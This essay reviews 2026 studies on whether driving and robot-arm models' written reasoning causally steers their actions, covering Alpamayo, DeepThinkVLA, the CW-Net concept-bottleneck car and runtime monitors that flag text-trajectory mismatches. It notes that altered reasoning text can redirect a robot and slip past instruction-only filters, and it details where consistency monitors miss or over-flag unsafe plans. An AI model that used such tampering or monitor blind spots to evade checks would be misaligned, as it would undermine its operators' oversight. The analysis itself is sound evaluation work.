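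Changing AutoVLA's stated decision had little effect on its path, so its high agreement score doesn't show that its text steers the car. The text and path can agree because both follow the navigation instructions. ORION's text and path also agreed well, though the text's meaning had little influence on the path.

The measurement may partly explain Alpamayo's low score. On a road that bends right, a car that moves slightly left to pass an obstacle still ends up to the right of where it started. Several published Alpamayo examples describe small "nudges" of this kind. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane would remove the problem. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 still suggest that its text is a poor guide to direction, but I would not read all 84 mismatches as contradictions.

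### Taking the named object out of the picture

Changing the text shows whether it influences the action, but not whether the object named in the text had any part in the decision. To test the object's role, Manalu and colleagues used the erasure test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. They used image-editing software to remove the object named as the reason in a model's text, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view. They also removed shadows and reflections, since a leftover tail-light glow could reveal that the truck was there. The models then generated new text and new planned paths from the edited images.

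The researchers prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new texts referred to the removed object as if it were still there. This is encouraging, because a model that produced stock reasons would sometimes have mentioned the removed object.

However, a parallel layer that only captioned the camera image would also pass this part of the test. The planned path has to respond too, and it didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same. This part of the study is qualitative, so it shows that such cases occur but not how common they are.

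### CausalDriveBench and its masking test

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify which objects matter to a driving decision. At a junction, a green light may be the reason a car proceeds, a pedestrian beside the crossing may matter only if they step out, and a parked van may not matter at all. The researchers labelled objects in real driving scenes this way and wrote 7,285 questions about them.

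The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%. Across the models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with accuracy in predicting the human driver's path (−0.1), although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan a path under an imagined change, such as a light turning red. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of 1,000 cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same in 34% and changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8%. These results are evidence against treating a fluent answer as a sign of good driving. They provide little evidence about whether a model's stated reason influences its action, because the imagined change was in the question and not in a reason the model wrote for its own action.

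A smaller experiment in the paper tests this directly. In one scene, a car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's text with five incompatible accounts: a pedestrian approaching, a red light that requires emergency braking, a reason to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn. They also blocked the model's access to the camera images, the car's recent motion, or both.

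The inserted text did not affect the paths planned by OpenREAD, another driving model, while it had the images. Its paths began to differ from text to text when the researchers blocked the images, and differed more when they also blocked the motion data. The text can therefore influence its path, but the images normally outweigh it. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path for all five texts in every condition, even with both the images and the motion data blocked. Chembu and colleagues conclude that its planner never uses the text.

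For Alpamayo, the test found that the text had no effect, but it included no case where text did have an effect to show that the test could detect one. An effect would be expected, because the text was the main source of information left once the images and motion data were removed, and single sentences changed the same model's actions in the other studies. A fault in how the text reached the planner would produce the same result as a planner that ignores text. Chembu and colleagues present the test as an existence proof from a single scene, which is too little to overturn experiments on hundreds of scenes.

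### Why the verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5 differ

Leaving the masking test aside, the two studies' measurements are compatible, although Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strong and Manalu and colleagues call it weak.

In the Uber study, Nguyen and colleagues used simulated images unlike those in the model's training data, and ran most of their tests on empty roads, where the only visible evidence against the text was the absence of an obstacle. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in the format that NVIDIA designed the model for. The unfamiliar images and the empty roads should both make text seem more influential in the Uber study.

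The two groups also tested different aspects of driving. The Uber group gave the car sentences instructing it to stop or accelerate, and measured how far forward it planned to go. The KAIST study's strongest evidence of disconnection concerns left and right. Text could well influence Alpamayo's speed more than its steering, since the shape of the road leaves little choice about where to steer.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies judged the size of the change. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with its ordinary variation, and found that braking text shifted the path by about one standard deviation. Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of losing the cameras, and even a very regular change can be only a fifth as large as that effect. In metres, the effects in the sceptical study were no smaller. False decisions moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 metres on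 average, though over about six seconds instead of two.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on real drives that they had rebuilt in simulation. They left the driving model unchanged and used a second network to steer its choice of words towards text that the second network predicted would be correct. In one case, the model had written that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. Replacing this with a sentence about the yellow left-turn arrow made the model plan to slow down, and cut its path error from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

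In 300 difficult clips, steering the text raised the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066. The total speed lost after these statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. Most of that increase came from the larger number of statements, since the loss per statement rose by only about a quarter.

The paper's main safety result is a 30.4% reduction in collisions in the 300 difficult clips, from 46 to 32. Across all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, because they rose from 98 to 104 in the other clips. The researchers chose the difficult clips because the unmodified model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route, and results selected for being bad tend to improve on a second run by chance alone. Chance may not explain all of the improvement, because a simpler way of choosing better text left collisions at 46 in the same clips. Even so, the experiment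 better supports the claim that text affects Alpamayo's driving than the claim that correcting the text makes it safer overall.

### Which Alpamayo-R1?

Comparing Alpamayo 1.5 with its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, might show whether training can make text more influential. In the Uber study, braking sentences shortened Alpamayo-R1's path by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres and Alpamayo 1.5's by 0.35 to 0.39 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which only Alpamayo 1.5 had.

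This may look like an error because the name Alpamayo-R1 covers more than one version of the model. *Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning at length, including the reward for agreement between text and movement. Manalu and colleagues, however, state that the public model they tested had only supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025) dates that model's release to December 2025 and notes that the company later renamed it Alpamayo 1. The higher agreement that NVIDIA's researchers achieved with the reward therefore doesn't apply to the model that the two outside groups downloaded.

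Manalu and colleagues say the public models differ only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger language model and more training data. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) names Cosmos-Reason2 as the newer model's base. Reinforcement learning may well have strengthened the link between text and action, but this comparison can't isolate its effect. A cleaner test would repeat the text replacements on the two versions that Foutter and colleagues compared, saved before and after reinforcement learning.

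### Correcting and corrupting a robot arm

Researchers can replace the text that a robot arm's model writes and measure whether the arm then succeeds or fails at its task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tests DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short text before each group of ten movements. The ten simulated tabletop tasks share one scene, so the camera image can't show which task the robot should do.

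Their edit replaces each object's name with another, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, the robot's own text, or both, and ran 600 attempts in each condition.

| Instruction | Robot's text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
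| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The central comparison is between the last two rows. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, but replacing the text with a correct version raised success by 47.8 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. The text therefore did more than restate the camera image.

Trinh and colleagues had predicted in writing that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but success stayed 38 points below it. The text thus affects success but doesn't fully replace the instruction.

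Wrong text also misled the robot. The researchers replayed five attempts at turning on the stove, each with altered text. In one, the text told the robot to "turn the knob on the cream cheese", and it never touched the stove. The text named an object on the table in the two attempts that failed, and objects that weren't there in the three that succeeded. Five attempts are few, but as with the car that ignored "road is clear" when another car filled its view, false text seems to do more harm when the scene allows the robot to act on it.

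Karnik and colleagues got a very different result with the same model. In 100 attempts at tasks from a related benchmark, it succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. None of the differences was statistically significant. The gripper commands changed in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited cases, but not in the direction described in the new text.

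Another test compared the gripper's movements with what the robot's own text announced. After a statement about grasping or releasing, the fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and barely moved the rest of the time. Steering the text raised the accuracy of statements about what the robot was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78%.

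Much of the conflict disappears if DeepThinkVLA uses its text mainly as a second copy of the instruction. Correct text helped most when the instruction was wrong. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the text was of little extra use, and many of their edits concerned movements rather than the choice of object. Their benchmark also includes task groups in which the scene alone reveals much of the task. When Trinh and colleagues corrupted the text in such groups, success fell by only 3 to 6 points, a drop that could easily go undetected in 100 attempts.

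A technical flaw may also have contributed. When Trinh and colleagues inserted text, their method doubled the markers at its beginning and end, and they didn't measure how this affected success. The doubling could explain some of the damage in the second row of the table, but hardly the rescue, because extra markers contain no information about which object to pick up.

A supervisor may be able to predict fairly well from DeepThinkVLA's text which object the robot is going for, but only poorly whether it is about to open its gripper.

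### Influence works in both directions

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If the text controls the action, reading it reveals something about the cause, but a mistake in the text can cause a driving mistake. Removing that control prevents this, but the text then explains little about why the vehicle acted as it did.

In the robot arm's model, the text influenced actions enough that correcting it could make a failing task succeed, but wrong text could also make a working task fail. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with ECoT, in which corrections based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Correcting a robot this way requires write access to its text, and an attacker with the same access could redirect the robot. Filters that check only the operator's instructions would miss the altered text.

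A design can have both weaknesses, so the trade-off is not a simple choice between them. ORION ignores the meaning of its text, so the text explains little, but 150 repetitions of "depicts" still shortened its planned path by 3.7 metres. A fully separate parallel layer guarantees robustness, but weak influence from meaning does not.

Designers could also limit the text's influence on safety-critical decisions, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. In the warehouse truck, for example, the text might be able to add a stop but never cancel one. The controller would plan one trajectory with the text and one without it, then follow the slower one. A false "aisle clear" would then have no effect on a truck that was already braking for a person. The same rule should have prevented the pedestrian crashes in Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, because the car always stopped when they left its own text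 in place.

Such a rule requires the controller to plan twice, and slower is not always safer, for instance when a car has to clear a junction. The rule also doesn't prevent needless stops. Alpamayo 1.5 would still have waited on the empty suburban road for animals that appeared only in its text.

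## Road tests of a car that decides by named concepts

When a controller writes free text, engineers need experiments to find out whether the words affect its movements. A concept bottleneck is meant to remove that doubt by making the planner decide from a short list of named quantities. In September 2026 *Nature* published road tests of a self-driving car with this kind of planner. Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional built the system, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and the car was Motional's. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, had described the design and first tests.

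### The planner before the change

CW-Net modifies DriveIRL, an experimental planner that Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues tested on the Las Vegas Strip (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). DriveIRL receives a map, a route and a list of nearby road users with their types, positions and speeds, but no camera images.

In a typical scene, the car generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A hand-written safety filter then removes the dangerous ones. The filter assumes that other vehicles brake hard while the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes firmly. It rejects the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres.

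A neural network scores the remaining trajectories, using inputs such as the time to a possible collision and the jerkiness of the movement. It learned from more than 500 hours of expert human driving. For each scene, training adjusted the score *r* of every candidate *τ* to make the human driver's choice more probable under this formula:

*P*(*τ*) = exp *r*(*τ*) / Σ exp *r*(*τ*′)

The sum covers all the candidates in the scene. If there were only two, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73%. If the human had taken the second, training would raise its score relative to the first.

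The inputs have clear meanings, but the network mixes them before it adds up each action's final score. An engineer can see that braking scored 2 and continuing scored 1, but not why.

### Putting named scores in front of the choice

CW-Net adds a concept classifier in the middle of the network. For each candidate, the classifier *g* takes the network's internal numbers *h*(*τ*) and outputs a set of concept scores, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". A new scoring layer *f* then rates the candidate from those scores alone:

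*c*(*τ*) = *g*(*h*(*τ*))

*s*(*τ*) = *f*(*c*(*τ*))

The planner selects the candidate with the highest *s*. The scoring layer has no other input, so it can't bypass the explanation by using the original data, whereas the robot models that write text can. A display in the car shows the concept scores and the planned trajectory.

Training had two aims, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The classifier was trained on 130 million labelled examples to predict which concepts apply to a scene. The modified planner was trained to imitate the original planner's driving decisions, so that adding concepts wouldn't make the car drive worse.

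The explanations describe the modified planner. They don't explain what the original planner would have done when the two choose differently. This avoids Rudin's objection to using a second model that imperfectly imitates the one in control, because the modified planner drives the car itself.

### Good driving from imprecise concepts

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the project, reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1% between CW-Net and leading driving algorithms. This is good evidence that the concept layer doesn't ruin ordinary driving, but weaker evidence about rare accidents, which an overall score can hide. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed one input from DriveIRL, its safety score fell from 0.925 to 0.917, also a difference of less than 1%, but its collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.005. In a test of 1,000 scenarios,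 that is roughly one collision against five. The increase could be chance, but the small change in the safety score is not a good reason to dismiss it.

The concept classifier did much worse. In the preprint, it found 77% of the true cases (its recall), and 23% of its positive results were true (its precision).

These figures are less bad than they look if most concepts are rare. Suppose the car is close to a cyclist in 100 of 10,000 cases. With 77% recall, the classifier finds 77 of them. With 23% precision, it also reports a cyclist in about 258 cases where none is close. It is still right in 97% of cases, because it correctly reports no cyclist in nearly all the others.

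For a safety driver, though, more than three in four reports of a nearby cyclist would be false. The display shows graded scores instead of a yes or no, which may help, but the driver then has to decide what a score of 0.4 means.

The preprint also reports 94% to 95% accuracy for the component that ranks the trajectories. A planner can evidently rank trajectories well using concept scores that are often wrong about the concepts. One harmless explanation is that the ranking depends on small differences between graded scores, which a yes-or-no count of errors ignores. Another possibility is that the scores contain useful information that has little to do with their names.

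### Parked cars and a traffic cone

Kenny and colleagues describe three events from the road tests, involving parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist. In the parked-car event, the car was running a parallel variant of CW-Net, so that event isn't evidence that concepts controlled the car.

In the second event, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display had shown a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle based on its training data, and that the displayed explanation helped the team understand and eventually fix the problem.

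Removing the cone convincingly tested the driver's theory by erasure. It didn't test the displayed explanation in the same way, because there was no stopped vehicle to remove. To test that explanation, an engineer would replay the event, force the "approaching stopped vehicle" score down and see whether the planner drove on. CW-Net's design makes this easy, which is an advantage over a caption.

Even a successful replay would leave some doubt about what the score meant. The classifier scores candidate trajectories, and human drivers often stop because a vehicle has stopped in front of them. The score might therefore respond partly to the shape of a stopping trajectory rather than to the presence of a vehicle. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) analysed the concepts inside other driving models and showed that their predictions often depended on this kind of non-causal correlation.

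The explanation was useful to the engineer either way, because it led the engineer to look for the problem in the planner instead of the cone. Testing cones of different sizes would have wasted a day.

### The cyclist the planner didn't know about

In the third event, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" was low. The driver noticed this and became more careful around the cyclist.

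Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive data about cyclists. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, but a rule-based backup system overrode it and braked.

This is the best argument for CW-Net in the road tests. The car's behaviour was reassuring, but the explanation gave cause for concern and described the planner accurately. A commentary based on the camera image could easily have repeated the driver's mistake.

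The low score on the display gave the driver reason to suspect a problem but didn't identify the cause. It could have meant that the planner had no cyclist data or that the classifier had made an error, since at 77% recall the classifier misses nearly a quarter of true cases. MIT News presents the display as having revealed the whole problem, but it took an investigation to find the missing input and the backup's role.

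### Explaining the planner and explaining the car

In the cyclist event Tomov describes, the car braked although no concept triggered it. This is a counterexample to his claim about CW-Net in the same article: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it."

The mistake is to treat the planner's choice as the car's action. Let *τ*\* be the planner's chosen trajectory and *o* the current observation. The car's action is then

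*a* = *b*(*τ*\*, *o*)

where *b* stands for everything between the planner and the wheels, including any backup. CW-Net explains how the planner arrived at *τ*\*. It has no access to *b*, so a faithful explanation of a dangerous plan can appear on the display while the car does something safe for another reason.

Besides the backup, Motional's tests placed Lab2Car, a wrapper for testing experimental planners on real cars, between the planner and the car. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) explains that the wrapper treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch and converts it into limits on where the car may be at each moment, taking account of the road edges and the predicted movement of other road users. The wrapper then calculates a comfortable trajectory within those limits, which the car follows.

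Lab2Car can greatly change the outcome. In simulations with a planner called Urban Driver, the car had 57 collisions per 1,000 scenarios when it tracked the planner's trajectory without avoiding obstacles, and 10 when Lab2Car made it stay behind other road users. On a private track, a safety driver had to take over twice when Lab2Car was ignoring moving obstacles, because the planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. With obstacle avoidance on, the safety driver never had to take over. Those later runs alone would have made Urban Driver look much better than it was.

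Heim and colleagues recognise that their wrapper can mask unsafe planning, and they suggest comparing the planner's sketch with the final trajectory. This comparison might have exposed the cyclist problem more directly than a concept score did. If the sketch runs through the cyclist and the final trajectory stops short, something other than the planner is keeping the cyclist safe. This check doesn't need a concept classifier, though the concepts may help explain why the planner chose that path.

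The concept scores also leave out decisions made before the scoring stage. Suppose DriveIRL generates 100 candidate trajectories and its safety filter rejects 97 because a van ahead might brake. The scoring layer picks the best of the remaining three, all of which slow the car. The concept scores can explain why the planner preferred one of the three, but the car slows because of the filter.

A full account of one stop would therefore need to include at least what perception detected, which candidates the filter removed, which concepts determined the choice among the rest, and whether anything changed the trajectory afterwards. Of these, CW-Net supplies the concepts that determined the choice.

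### What else a concept score can carry

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". This is right in one sense, because the scoring layer receives only the concept scores, so changing them can change the chosen trajectory. CW-Net does better than any parallel layer when judged by the causal-relevance test that Barez and colleagues apply to written reasoning.

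But drivers rely on the names, and the wiring doesn't guarantee that a score carries only what its name says.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains why. Ordinary training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't require it to exclude other information. Researchers call the presence of this extra information *leakage*. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.84 may both mean "yes" to a reader, while the next layer uses the difference between them as information about the curve of the road. In the extreme case, a single component could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

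One experiment uses computer-generated pictures of objects in a coloured room. The network has to name the object's shape, but its concepts cover only other properties, such as the object's colour and size, which give almost no information about shape. The standard concept bottleneck predicted every concept correctly and also named the shape correctly 100% of the time. Other versions, which passed on only yes-or-no concept values, named the shape correctly about 30% of the time. Nearly all of the standard model's success therefore came from information that its concept names didn't mention.

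The effect can be much smaller. In photographs of birds, where the concepts are features like those in a field guide, the standard model identified 77.6% of species, and a version with strong penalties for unrelated information identified 73.5%. A bottleneck seems to leak more when the named concepts are less sufficient for the task. Planning demands more detail than concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle" provide, since they don't specify whether to brake at two or three metres per second squared.

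This makes CW-Net's good driving an ambiguous result. A small loss of performance could mean that the concepts capture nearly everything that matters for choosing a trajectory, or that the scores also carry information the concepts leave out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that such leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage partly because a network restricted to its concepts can perform substantially worse.

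The labels in CW-Net's training data may make the problem worse. MIT News describes the training examples as scenes, each labelled with several concepts. Phan-Minh and colleagues had earlier tagged whole 11-second scenarios with labels such as "intersection" and "stopped", and CW-Net's first set of concepts uses the same names. If the labels apply to whole scenes, every candidate trajectory in a scene has the same labels. A perfect classifier would then give all the trajectories identical scores, and the scoring layer could not choose between braking and continuing.

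Suppose the label "close to cyclist" is true for a whole scene. The classifier might still give 0.93 to a trajectory that continues and 0.88 to one that brakes, and the scoring layer could use this difference to pick the braking trajectory. But the label doesn't define what the difference means. It might reflect the distance to the cyclist, which would be fine, or how smoothly the car brakes.

If the researchers labelled each candidate trajectory separately, the objection largely disappears, because one that passes close to a cyclist differs from one that stops. The preprint doesn't test which is the case, so I would treat scene-level labelling as a plausible reading but not an established fault.

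Engineers could check for leakage in several ways:

- *Shuffled labels.* *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after randomly reassigning the concept labels between examples, so that they contain no information about the input or the right answer. If CW-Net still drove well after this, it would not need the meanings of its concepts in order to drive.
- *Extra information.* *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a measure of how much more a predicted concept reveals about the right answer than the concept's true value does. For CW-Net, the right answer would be the human driver's trajectory. One model in that work scored close to zero only because it made its predictions from the image and not from its concepts, so a low score is reassuring only when there is no bypass.
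- *Rounded scores.* Engineers could round each score to 0 or 1 before the scoring layer reads it. This is a crude test, since a graded score can also contain legitimate information, such as how close the cyclist is.

Training can also reduce leakage. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty for anything in a score that its concept label couldn't predict. In the coloured-room pictures, the strongest penalty removed all the leakage they measured, but accuracy fell to the same 30% or so. A car's developers would face a milder trade-off between scores that reflect only their named concepts and a planner that drives as well as before.

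This does little to undermine the explanation of the cyclist event. The planner had no data about cyclists, so a low cyclist score was correct whatever else the score contained. The explanation of the cone event is more vulnerable, because it depends on a high score measuring the concept it is named after.

### Better predictions, and no count of crashes

CW-Net's developers also tested whether concept explanations correct false beliefs. In the preprint's online study of 120 people, average agreement with a mistaken account of the car's behaviour was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference is large, and this measure is more useful than trust because the researchers knew which belief was wrong.

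The published paper reports two online studies, according to The Rundown. The first involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. The second involved 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This comparison is fair because any extra information might help people predict a car's movements. The explanations improved predictions, including during surprising events.

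However, a person was driving the car in the public-road recordings made for the second study, so the planner's concept scores could not have affected how the car moved. The study therefore supports the claim that concepts help people anticipate driving. It doesn't show that people benefited from the causal link between concepts and action, which distinguishes CW-Net from a parallel layer. To show that, researchers would have to compare the controlling version with the parallel variant on the same events.

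MIT News suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist problem could slow down or take over sooner. This is plausible, and the safety driver did become more cautious, but the trial didn't measure whether explanations led to timely takeovers or establish that they prevented any crashes. In the cyclist event, the backup was already stopping the car, so the explanation would likely have helped on later drives, after the driver had learned to distrust the planner or an engineer had repaired it.

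Three selected events also can't show how often the display would mislead drivers. With a precision of 23%, it could give several false reasons for concern for each useful warning, and drivers might learn to ignore it. According to The Rundown, the developers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them.

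A trial that measured takeovers would need planner faults that the driver didn't expect, some runs with the display and some without, and a record of when the driver reached for the controls. It would also need to count unnecessary takeovers, since braking hard for a cyclist who isn't there can also cause a crash.

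## Checking the explanation while the robot runs

In the road test with the cyclist, a safety driver noticed that the car's displayed reasons didn't match what it was doing. Software called a runtime monitor could make the same comparison for every plan, raising an alarm when the stated reasoning and the planned trajectory disagree. The alarm could be useful even if the text doesn't influence the trajectory, as long as unsafe plans contradict their text much more often than safe ones do.

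### A third of the texts were unusable

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in a simulator that reconstructs real drives and collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory, chosen to cover many kinds of scene and manoeuvre. Before comparing each text with its trajectory, annotators judged whether the text was reliable, without using the trajectory. A reliable text had to make claims that matched the camera images, propose a safe manoeuvre, and give a reason that supported the manoeuvre.

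Fifty of the 150 texts failed. In 43 of them, the images didn't support what the text claimed. One told the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Seven of the failed texts proposed something unsafe, and six were incoherent. Some texts failed in two ways.

The text was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping to a lane, but in only 16 of 42 cases of changing lanes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. These samples are small, but they suggest that the text is least dependable when the car has to deal with other traffic.

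Comparing a trajectory with its text is meaningless if the text is unreliable. In one case, the text's instruction was to nudge left to overtake, although another car was coming the other way. A consistency check would pass a trajectory that matched this text and raise an alarm for a safer one that didn't. Yu and colleagues therefore tested their monitors only on the 100 pairs with reliable text. In 26 of these, the trajectory contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or departed from it substantially.

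### Comparing a sentence with a path

Software can't directly compare a sentence such as "nudge left due to the trash bin" with a list of positions. Yu and colleagues built three monitors that get around this problem in different ways.

The *rule-based monitor* assigns labels from a fixed list to both the text and the path. It labels the text by looking up about 200 phrases, and the path by applying limits on speed, acceleration and curvature. It then checks that every manoeuvre in the text appears in the path, in the same order. This takes about two milliseconds, but the monitor fails on unfamiliar wording.

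The *ego-frame monitor* gives a language model the sentence and the car's position and motion, sampled every 0.8 seconds. The "ego" vehicle is the one under test, and all positions are relative to where it starts and the way it is facing. The language model scores how well the sentence matches the driving data from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The *lane-aware monitor* adds the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which it calculates from a detailed road map. In the trash bin example, the car nudged left as described in the text, moving from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Its path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading because the road bent right. Manalu and colleagues' left-right test did not correct for bends in the road.

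Yu and colleagues measured each monitor's accuracy with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of real contradictions that the monitor finds):

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best version used Claude Opus 5.5 with lane information. It raised 25 alarms, 21 of them correct, and missed 5 contradictions. Its precision was 84%, its recall 81% and its F1 0.82, compared with an F1 of 0.38 for the rule-based monitor. Without lane information, the same model raised 15 false alarms instead of 4, and its F1 was 0.61. Across the four models that Yu and colleagues tried, adding lane information raised F1 from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

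A small model with lane information (0.71) did better than a much stronger model without it (0.61). The data a monitor receives seems to matter more than how capable its language model is. However, the lane-aware version also had adapted instructions and examples, which may account for some of the gain.

Lane information doesn't help with claims about other vehicles. To check "keep distance to the lead vehicle", the monitor would need the size of the gap, but it receives only the car's own motion. One model treated mild acceleration as a sign that the car was closing the gap, and raised an alarm about a plan that the annotators considered consistent and safe.

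### From contradictions to unsafe plans

A contradiction can be harmless, as when a car writes "change lane" but stays in its lane. The annotators therefore also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it. Nine of the 100 would, and seven of those nine contradicted their text.

So a perfect consistency check would raise 26 alarms, 7 for unsafe plans and 19 for safe ones, and would miss 2 unsafe plans. The table compares this with the monitors' actual results and with two simpler methods that don't read the text.

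| Check | Alarms | Unsafe plans caught (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect consistency check | 26 | 7 | 19 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 45 | 7 | 38 |
| Ego-frame, Claude Opus 5.5 | 33 | 5 | 28 |
| Rule-based | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 37 | 4 | 33 |
| Unusual camera image (better of two versions) | 19 | 3 | 16 |

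The best monitor raises one fewer false alarm than the perfect check because it misses five harmless contradictions but wrongly flags four consistent plans. Most of its false alarms are real contradictions that happen to be safe, so better language models could hardly improve it as a safety check.

Nine unsafe plans is also a very small sample. Seven of them contradicted their text, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 45% to 94%. Yu and colleagues added 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, and a similar proportion, 10 of the 15, contradicted their text. The language-model monitors flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, but lane information made no clear difference with these plans.

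The figures get worse when the unreliable texts are included. The full set of 150 pairs contains 17 unsafe trajectories, 8 of which came with unreliable text. A perfect consistency check would catch only 7 of the 17 if it had to set those texts aside.

If a perfect filter also raised an alarm for every unreliable text, the two checks together would catch 15 of the 17 unsafe plans. But they would raise 76 alarms for 150 plans, and 61 of those would be false. No such filter exists; people identified the unreliable texts by hand.

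False alarms would outnumber real ones even more on ordinary roads, where unsafe plans are much rarer than 9 in 100. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe and the best monitor kept its present error rates, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each unsafe plan. In a car that plans ten times a second, that would be about two false alarms a second. Routine driving would probably cause fewer, since Yu and colleagues deliberately chose varied scenes, but even a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean an alarm every ten seconds.

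One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. With the smallest language model, this raised precision in finding contradictions from 58% to 88% but lowered recall from 88% to 60%.

Speed is another obstacle. The smallest language model took 30.5 seconds to check one plan, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel more than 400 metres. A larger model took 3.75 seconds. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of writing an answer, took a tenth of a second but raised more than twice as many false alarms as Opus 5.5, the most accurate model. Yu and colleagues have no timing for Opus 5.5.

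### When a worse image changes the text

A monitor could also watch the text for sudden changes. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, using both clear images and versions with eight kinds of damage, including noise, darkness and fog. The text changed in about a third of the comparisons. When it changed, the planned trajectory moved 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same.

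Those distances are less alarming than they sound because they combine the differences at all 64 points on the path. According to the formula, each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A value of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. A different path is also not always worse. Under the heaviest noise, the average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

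Priyadershi and Frtunikj also used a change in the text as an alarm. They counted a plan as unsafe if the combined distance across its points exceeded 5 metres, or about 0.6 metres per point, which would often be harmless. With slight noise, the alarm caught 79% of these plans and went off for 4% of the others. It did worse with the heaviest noise, catching 63% and going off for 27%. The model wrote phrases like "the lane ahead is clear" just as confidently from damaged images as from clear ones.

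The researchers describe the relationship as correlational, because the text and the trajectory may both respond to the same damaged images. The alarm also needs an undamaged version of each image for comparison, which a moving car doesn't have. Comparing the text from one moment to the next might work instead, but they haven't tested this.

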